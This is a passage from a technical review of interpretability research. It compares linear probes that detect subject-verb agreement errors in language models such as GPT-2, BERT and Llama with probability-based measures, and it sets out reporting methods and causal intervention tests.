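The published comparisons on agreement are weakest in how they score the model's output. Wang and colleagues' probe has a paired accuracy of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.82 for sentence probabilities, but other ways of using the output do better than sentence probabilities. White and Arase's models, which included Llama 3.1 8B, scored nine points higher on agreement pairs with common words when the researchers compared answers to a question about grammaticality instead of sentence probabilities. That gain is an average over seven models on different pairs, so it can't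 be subtracted directly from the probe's 12-point lead. Still, most of that lead might disappear against a better output score.

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with asking the models, after a few worked examples, whether a sentence was grammatical. The probes were more accurate in every model and on every dataset. But this comparison used thresholded accuracy, with the more probable of *Yes* and *No* counted as the model's answer. A model biased towards *Yes* loses accuracy on this metric that it wouldn't lose if the two sentences of a pair were compared with each other. The fair test would be to compare the sentences in each pair using both the probe's score and the logit difference between *Yes* and *No*.

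Many researchers train probes on wrong answers they made up. Such answers are often improbable, so the probe may learn to detect improbable text instead of errors. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers that the model itself had given to questions it had also answered correctly. They didn't test whether made-up answers would have caused this problem.

The same worry applies to Wang and colleagues' corrupted sentences, because the random words in them must be very improbable. However, the weak correlations and the plausibility results suggest that their probe doesn't simply measure probability. For agreement, a researcher can follow Gekhman and colleagues by training the probe on wrong verbs that the model gives a high probability, such as *are* after *The key to the cabinets* when the model rates it as more likely than *is*.

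### How to report the comparison

Both methods should be tested on the same minimal pairs, none of which were used to train the probe. The pairs need equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, both with and without attractors. The two scores should cover the same stretch of text, so the natural counterpart to a probe on the hidden state at the verb is the log probability of the verb, and to a probe at the full stop, the log probability of the whole sentence.

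The researcher then computes a paired accuracy and an AUC for each method on every construction. The researcher should compute the AUC within each construction before pooling, because templates differ in length and vocabulary, and a pooled AUC mixes those differences with grammar. The output scores should include the probability of the verb alone, the probability of the whole sentence, and the model's answer when asked whether the sentence is grammatical, and the probe has to beat the best of them. The researcher should choose both the best output score and the probe's layer on separate sentences, since otherwise the method with more versions to choose from has an advantage.

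Thresholded accuracy is worth reporting only if someone needs a yes-or-no verdict on single sentences, as in a grammar checker. Both methods then need a cutoff chosen on separate data. Confidence intervals are best computed by resampling whole templates, if there are enough of them, because pairs from the same template aren't independent.

Even a full set of such figures doesn't show whether the two methods succeed on the same pairs. To find out, the researcher counts the pairs in a two-by-two table: both methods right, only the probe right, only the probabilities right, and both wrong. For example, on agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities score 0.82 and the probe 0.94. With 1,000 pairs, both of the following (made-up) sets of counts would produce those scores.

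| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 820 | 760 |
| Only the probe right | 120 | 180 |
| Only the probabilities right | 0 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 |

In case A, the probe gets every pair right that the probabilities get right, and 120 more. In case B, each method gets right every pair that the other gets wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.45 in case A and −0.10 in case B. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the accuracies alone.

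Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, show how much the item level can matter. They studied a different kind of probe, which recovers a sentence's grammatical tree (which word depends on which) from the hidden states. Across 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, models whose trees were easier to recover did no better on BLiMP pairs. For subject-verb agreement, the probes' scores explained at most 4% of the variation in paired accuracy, and the slope was negative, though none of these results was statistically significant.

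They then took the two agreement templates on which models did worst in the original BLiMP study. For each pair, they checked whether the probe found the link between subject and verb in the grammatical sentence, and whether the model preferred that sentence. The two outcomes matched on only 40% to 60% of the pairs, depending on the model, which is about as often as independent outcomes would match. For example, if the probe found the link in 60% of the sentences and the model preferred the right sentence in 70% of the pairs, independent outcomes would match 54% of the time.

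Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests remain the gold standard for measuring a model's syntactic knowledge. Their evidence supports this for tree probes but leaves the question open for error probes, because their probes used only the grammatical sentence of each pair, and finding the subject of a correct verb is a different task from marking a wrong verb. Anaphor agreement was the only category with a significant correlation, and the researchers distrust even that result, because a control probe trained only on word meaning could also predict accuracy on one of BLiMP's other tasks.

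A two-by-two table for error probes should come with each pair's verb, its number of attractors, whether its subject is singular or plural, and how strongly each method favoured its choice. Retraining the probe on another sample will move pairs between cells when their two sentences have almost the same score. It is therefore worth training the probe several times, as Li and Kim did, and counting a pair as a disagreement only if it stays in the same cell in most runs.

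## Explaining disagreements and testing whether the model uses the encoded information

On some minimal pairs, a model gives the right verb the higher probability, but an error probe fails to flag the wrong one. On others, the probe flags an error in the sentence with the higher probability. Each kind of disagreement has several possible causes, which a few extra measurements on the same sentences can usually narrow down. Testing whether the model's output depends on the information a probe reads requires an intervention.

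### The model prefers the right verb but the probe finds no error

The model may simply never compute a mismatch, but before drawing that conclusion, a researcher has to rule out problems with the probe.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is too weak to pass the probe's cutoff | Compute the AUC over verbs | AUC clearly above 0.5, F1 near the baseline |
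| The signal is in another layer | Probe every layer and choose one on separate sentences | Scores rise in some layers |
| The model compares the numbers only after the verb | Probe each token from the verb to the full stop | Scores rise after the verb |
| The training sentences were too few or too different | Add more of them, then train on the test templates | Scores climb in either case |
| The state has both numbers, but not their mismatch | Give the probe a small hidden layer | Only the larger probe succeeds |
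| The model has lost the subject's number by the verb | Probe for that number at the verb, with right and wrong verbs | Accuracy near chance |

The AUC is the easiest check because the scores already exist. The last two rows concern the model itself and are convincing only when the other checks have found nothing.

### The conflict over GPT-2

The best-documented disagreement concerns the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Davis and colleagues found that their probes barely beat the baseline on it, while Li and Kim found a signal for grammaticality in all 25 of their models, including this one.

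There is good evidence that GPT-2 prefers the right verb. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured preferences in five sizes of GPT-2. Let $G_{sg}$ be the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's after a singular subject, and $G_{pl}$ the same ratio after the plural form of that subject. For one sentence frame and one verb, their measure comes to

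$$\text{total effect} = G_{sg} \cdot G_{pl} - 1$$

The total effect averaged between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size, in sentences like *The athlete confuses*, where the verb directly follows its subject. A total effect of 1,000 means the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, since 32 squared is about 1,000. A few extreme pairs can dominate an average of ratios, so the average doesn't show how often a model prefers the right verb. Still, the effect was close to zero in models with random weights.

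The two probing studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Davis and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Test errors | Wrong verbs in Marvin and Linzen's templates | 67 BLiMP templates, six of them on subject-verb agreement |
| Token | Every word, with one set of weights | Full stop, or the critical word in 40 templates |
| Layer | Each of the twelve | The last |
| Training sentences | 1,936 from learners or Wikipedia edits | 1,600 from linguists' examples or one template |
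| Criterion | F1 above that of flagging every verb | Accuracy significantly above shuffled labels and at least five points higher |

The numbers of training sentences are too similar to explain the conflict. The choice of layer can't explain it either, because Li and Kim found a signal using GPT-2's last layer. That layer's F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.34 with the two training sets, well below the best layer's 0.45 and 0.48.

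The difference in test sentences matters more. Apart from the 14-million-parameter Pythia, every model in Li and Kim's first experiment succeeded on at least 27 of the 67 templates. GPT-2 could reach that number without succeeding on any of the six subject-verb agreement templates. Four of those six test regular and irregular plurals, and only two are built around a distracting noun. Most of the sentences in Davis and colleagues' test contain an object relative clause. So a model could have a signal for grammaticality in general but a weak or missing signal for agreement across a clause.

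The criterion may account for most of what remains. About 27% of the verbs in Davis and colleagues' test are wrong. Call this share $\pi$, and suppose that the probe's scores for right and wrong verbs follow normal distributions of equal spread, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. A probe that flags every verb scoring above $t$ then has

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi\,\Phi(d - t)}{\pi + \pi\,\Phi(d - t) + (1 - \pi)\,\Phi(-t)}$$

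A probe that classifies 57% of a balanced set correctly has a $d$ of about 0.35, and its accuracy exceeds Li and Kim's five-point margin. But its F1 at the best possible cutoff is 0.44, against a baseline of 0.43. At 62% accuracy, the best F1 is 0.48. GPT-2's peak F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.48 fall in this range, so the two studies may have detected a weak signal of about the same strength and described it differently.

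Davis and colleagues also gave their probe a harder task, which was to score every word. Li and Kim compared states at a single point in each sentence and centred them by token, which makes a small difference easier to find.

A researcher could settle the disagreement by running both kinds of probe on GPT-2 with the same agreement sentences. The probes should read every layer, at the verb and at each later token, and the researcher should report the AUC alongside the preference score. If the AUC at the verb is around 0.6, the disagreement was about the criterion. If it stays at 0.5 even for probes trained on the test templates, GPT-2 predicts the verb without linearly encoding the error.

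Model size probably matters too. Wang and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.82 on agreement from Llama 3.2 1B, which is roughly ten times as large, but they also trained their probe on far more sentences and used activations from a middle layer.

### The probe finds the error but the model prefers the wrong verb

Suppose that a model gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The key to the cabinets*, but a probe flags *are* as an error once the model has processed it. In an autoregressive model, the preference depends on the state at *cabinets*, while the probe reads the state at *are*. Attention at *are* can draw on *key* again with the verb now in the input, so the model may compare the number of the subject and verb there, a comparison that was not useful one word earlier.

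A number probe at *cabinets* can test this. If the probe predicts "plural", the model had the wrong number when it predicted the verb, and the correct match arose only at the verb itself. If the probe predicts "singular", the right information was present but did not determine the output.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues made this kind of comparison for an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. They trained number probes on its states and tested them separately on sentences where the model preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. For the upper layer's hidden state, average accuracy was 90% when the model preferred the right verb and 62% when it preferred the wrong one. In wrong-verb sentences with an attractor three words after the subject, accuracy fell below chance once the network had processed the attractor, as the states then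 pointed towards the attractor's number. Accuracy was already lower at the subject itself, before any attractor, so part of the problem arose there.

A model can also make errors when its states contain the information it needs. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied a network that learned to restore missing word endings in Basque. Even where the network predicted the wrong ending, classifiers trained on its states could recover much of the information needed for the right one. However, those classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have combined pieces of information that the network itself never combined.

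Other influences on probability can also outweigh the subject's number. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a singular subject and $-1$ for a plural one, and write the log odds of the singular verb over the plural verb as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{singular verb})}{P(\text{plural verb})} = a + 2\kappa s$$

where $\kappa$ measures the influence of the subject's number and $a$ covers everything that favours one verb form regardless of the subject, such as its frequency or a familiar sequence like *cabinets are*. The model chooses correctly for both kinds of subject only if $a$ lies between $-2\kappa$ and $2\kappa$. Outside that range it gets one kind wrong, even though the subject's number affects the odds in the right direction.

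Finlayson and colleagues' total effect separates the two influences. With these log odds, $G_{sg} = e^{2\kappa + a}$ and $G_{pl} = e^{2\kappa - a}$, so their product is $e^{4\kappa}$ and $a$ cancels. As a made-up example, suppose a model gives *is* 0.05 and *are* 0.10 after *The key to the cabinets*, and *is* 0.01 and *are* 0.20 after *The keys to the cabinets*. It prefers the wrong verb after the singular subject, where $G_{sg}$ is 0.5. But $G_{pl}$ is 20, so the product is 10 and the total effect, which is the product minus 1, is 9. The subject's number therefore clearly influences the choice. If the total effect were near zero, the number would have little or no influence on it.

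Finlayson and colleagues also found that plural subjects always had the larger ratio in GPT-2, whatever the construction or the attractor's number. They suggest that plural verbs may be GPT-2's default, since English marks the singular with *-s*. Solinsky and Pakhomov instead concluded that the singular is the default for subjects. Both can be true, because a form like *confuse* is also the infinitive and the form used with *I* and *you*, which could raise its probability without changing how the model represents the subject.

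### How an intervention works

An intervention can remove a property from the hidden states or change its value. Removing it takes five steps.

1. Run the model on many sentences, collect the hidden states at one token and layer, and train a linear probe $w$ for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from each state:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

3. Train a new probe on the changed states. It will often find another direction that encodes the same property, so remove that as well, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the commoner label.
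4. Let the model continue from the changed states, and measure how often it still gives the right verb the higher probability.
5. Repeat the procedure with the same number of random directions, to see how much damage comes simply from removing part of the state.

After the states are centred, subtracting the projection twice flips a property instead of removing it. A state that pointed towards "singular" then points equally far towards "plural", and if the model uses this direction, its verb choice should shift towards the plural form.

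Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the removal procedure to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed six properties, none of them grammatical number, and measured how often BERT still predicted the word at each position. The table shows last-layer results for four of the properties, from tests in which BERT had access to the words themselves. Its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
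|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role of the word | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify where phrases start far more accurately than guessing, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not significantly related to the effect of removing the property. Part of speech did matter, since removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical roles is nearly uninformative because the procedure removed 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

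Elazar and colleagues also tested whether removing a property removed other information. They supplied the property's true label as an extra input and retrained the final prediction step. This restored word prediction for part of speech (97.3%) but not for grammatical roles (73.8%), so removing grammatical roles had also removed other information.

Their results also depended on the layer and on the input. When they blanked out the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries did reduce accuracy in layers 5 to 7. Part of speech mattered most in layer 3 when the word was blanked out and in layer 11 when it was visible. This matters for agreement because Goldberg's preference test blanks out the verb, whereas an error probe needs the verb to be visible. An intervention that has no effect in one setting may still have an effect in the other.

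An average over all words can hide a large effect on a few of them. When the model had to predict blanked-out words, removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on determiners such as *the* from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. A researcher studying agreement should therefore measure the effect on verb choice directly.

### What happens when researchers change number

Lasri and colleagues used the same procedure to remove grammatical number from BERT's representations, then tested its verb choices on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. Removing number at the subject reduced accuracy only in the first eight layers, while removing it at the blanked verb reduced accuracy only after the ninth. We would expect this pattern if number moves from the subject to the verb position between the early and late layers. Intervening on *key* in layer 10 would wrongly suggest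 that BERT ignores the subject's number, because the information has already moved by then.

Lasri and colleagues also swapped the two sets of directions. Removing the verb's number directions from the subject did not affect verb choice, and neither did removing the noun's directions from the verb position. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together would still detect number accurately, but its directions do not reliably show what BERT uses. Removing such directions harmed verb choice at the subject but hardly at the verb position.

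Blocking attention over ranges of layers shows how the subject's number reaches the verb. Stopping the verb position from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points, with the largest effect from blocking layers 2 to 8. Blocking any single layer did almost nothing. The subject's number therefore reaches the verb largely through other words, and the model has enough alternative routes to compensate when one layer is blocked.

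Adding the right information to a model can show that the model uses it, just as removing information can. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues paused their LSTM after the subject and applied number probes to its hidden states and memory cells. They then adjusted these values slightly to bring the probes' output closer to the correct number, and the network processed the rest of the sentence from the new values.

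| Test sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 41 original sentences | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| 369 nonsense versions of them | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The gain on the original sentences is larger in percentage terms, but it comes from only three more correct sentences (from 32 to 35). The nonsense versions, which replace the content words with random words of the same type, went from 261 to 279 correct and are better evidence. In one original sentence, *An official estimate issued in 2003*, the model had scored *suggest* slightly above *suggests* (−5.70 against −5.75). After the change the scores were −6.44 and −5.69, so the correction came almost entirely from making the wrong verb less likely.

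The procedure shows that the probe's direction influences the verb choice several words later. It isn't a way to improve a language model on new text, because it uses the correct answer to decide which way to move the state. The study has no control with a random change of the same size or a change towards the wrong number. The latter should lower accuracy if the interpretation is right.

Finlayson and colleagues intervened without a probe. They ran the model on a sentence opening such as *The mother behind the cars*, and again with *mothers*, recording each neuron's value both times. They then reran the original with one neuron set to its value from the other version, and measured how much the odds between *approves* and *approve* changed. Because the replacement value comes from real text, it is less likely than a deletion to put the model in a state it does not normally reach.

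They did this for six constructions, with 300 sentence beginnings each, and looked at the 5% of neurons with the largest effect in each layer. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects in GPT-2 increased up to the top layers. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet had a single pattern for all constructions. GPT-2 therefore seems to handle neighbouring and separated subjects differently, so an intervention tested only on *The author laughs* may miss the mechanism that handles *The key to the cabinets*.

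Larger GPT-2 models spread the effect over more neurons, so changing one neuron at a time affected the verb choice less. Finlayson and colleagues did not change groups of neurons together, and their attempts with attention heads gave inconsistent results.

All three agreement studies change the grammatical number that the model uses to choose a verb. They help explain why it prefers one form, but they do not test whether it uses a signal that a verb already in the sentence is wrong.

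### Intervening on the error signal

The two main studies of grammaticality probes in autoregressive models do not include this test. Wang and colleagues read the hidden states without changing them, and Li and Kim leave causal links to future work. Related research looks for the parts of a model that respond to syntax. As Li and Kim describe it, Duan and colleagues' *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (2025) traces how specialisation for particular constructions develops by comparing the hidden states that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences produce.

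Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found units that several kinds of agreement share. Li and Kim cite this as evidence that a small number of units are responsible for differences in probability, but *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that the study doesn't verify a direct causal effect on behaviour. Even if Li and Kim's reading is correct, the units would explain how a model prefers grammatical sentences but leave open whether it uses a record of an error.

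Verb choice, the usual measure, can't show whether an autoregressive model uses the error information encoded at the verb. The model assigns probabilities to *is* and *are* before it computes the state at *are*, so removing an error direction from that state can change only later predictions.

A researcher could instead add the error direction earlier, at *cabinets*, to see whether it makes a wrong verb more likely. This doesn't work in the last layer. Leaving aside rescaling, adding a fixed vector $d$ there changes the log odds of *is* over *are* by

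$$d \cdot (u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}})$$

which is the same after *key* as after *keys*. It favours one verb form everywhere, whereas a push towards errors would have to favour *are* after *key* and *is* after *keys*. The change would have to take place in an earlier layer, so that later layers could combine it with the subject's number.

The most direct test is to ask the model whether the sentence is grammatical and intervene at the verb. Marks and Tegmark similarly moved hidden states along a direction for truth, and the model's answers changed. For agreement, the test needs a model that correctly judges a good share of both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and whose error probe works well in the middle layers, as it does in Llama 3.1 8B.

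The researcher first computes the difference of means, $\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0$, between correct and faulty sentences at the verb, using equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. This is the error direction. For each faulty test sentence, the researcher then changes the state at the verb to

$$h' = h + \frac{\theta \cdot (\mu^1 - h)}{\theta \cdot \theta}\, \theta$$

which gives it the average score of a correct sentence and leaves all other directions alone. The model continues from there through the question, and the researcher records the change in the logit of *Yes* minus the logit of *No*. Replacing $\mu^1$ with $\mu^0$ inside the bracket does the reverse to correct sentences. If the model uses the signal, its answers should move towards *Yes* in the faulty sentences and towards *No* in the correct ones.

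The intervention needs several controls. A change of the same size in a random direction shouldn't affect the answers, and neither should a change along the direction for the verb's number. The intervention also shouldn't affect answers to unrelated questions, such as whether the sentence mentions a key. If it does, it may just be making the model more inclined to say *Yes*.

If the removal changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret. While processing the question, the model can attend to *key* and *are* again and compare them without using the state that the researcher changed. The signal may also exist in several copies. Wang and colleagues found that even probes on small random sets of neurons could detect ungrammatical sentences fairly well, which suggests that removing one direction in one layer leaves much of the signal in place. The researcher would therefore have to repeat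 the removal across later layers and tokens, and compare it with random removals of the same size, before concluding that the model doesn't use the signal.

A second measurement is which verb the model predicts later in the sentence. After *The key to the cabinets are on the table and*, the next verb could agree with the subject or repeat the earlier mistake. If changing the error direction at the first *are* shifts the odds between *is* and *are* at the second verb, the model uses the signal in ordinary prediction. This would be stronger evidence than a change in its answers, because the text doesn't ask for a judgment of grammar.

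ELECTRA was trained to detect replaced words, so it can be used to check the intervention. Its output at *are* should depend on the direction that Davis and colleagues' probes found with an F1 of 0.95. If removing that direction in layer 9 did not change ELECTRA's judgments of wrong verbs, the problem would more likely be with the intervention than with the model, and a similar null result for Llama would be weak evidence that Llama does not use the encoded information.
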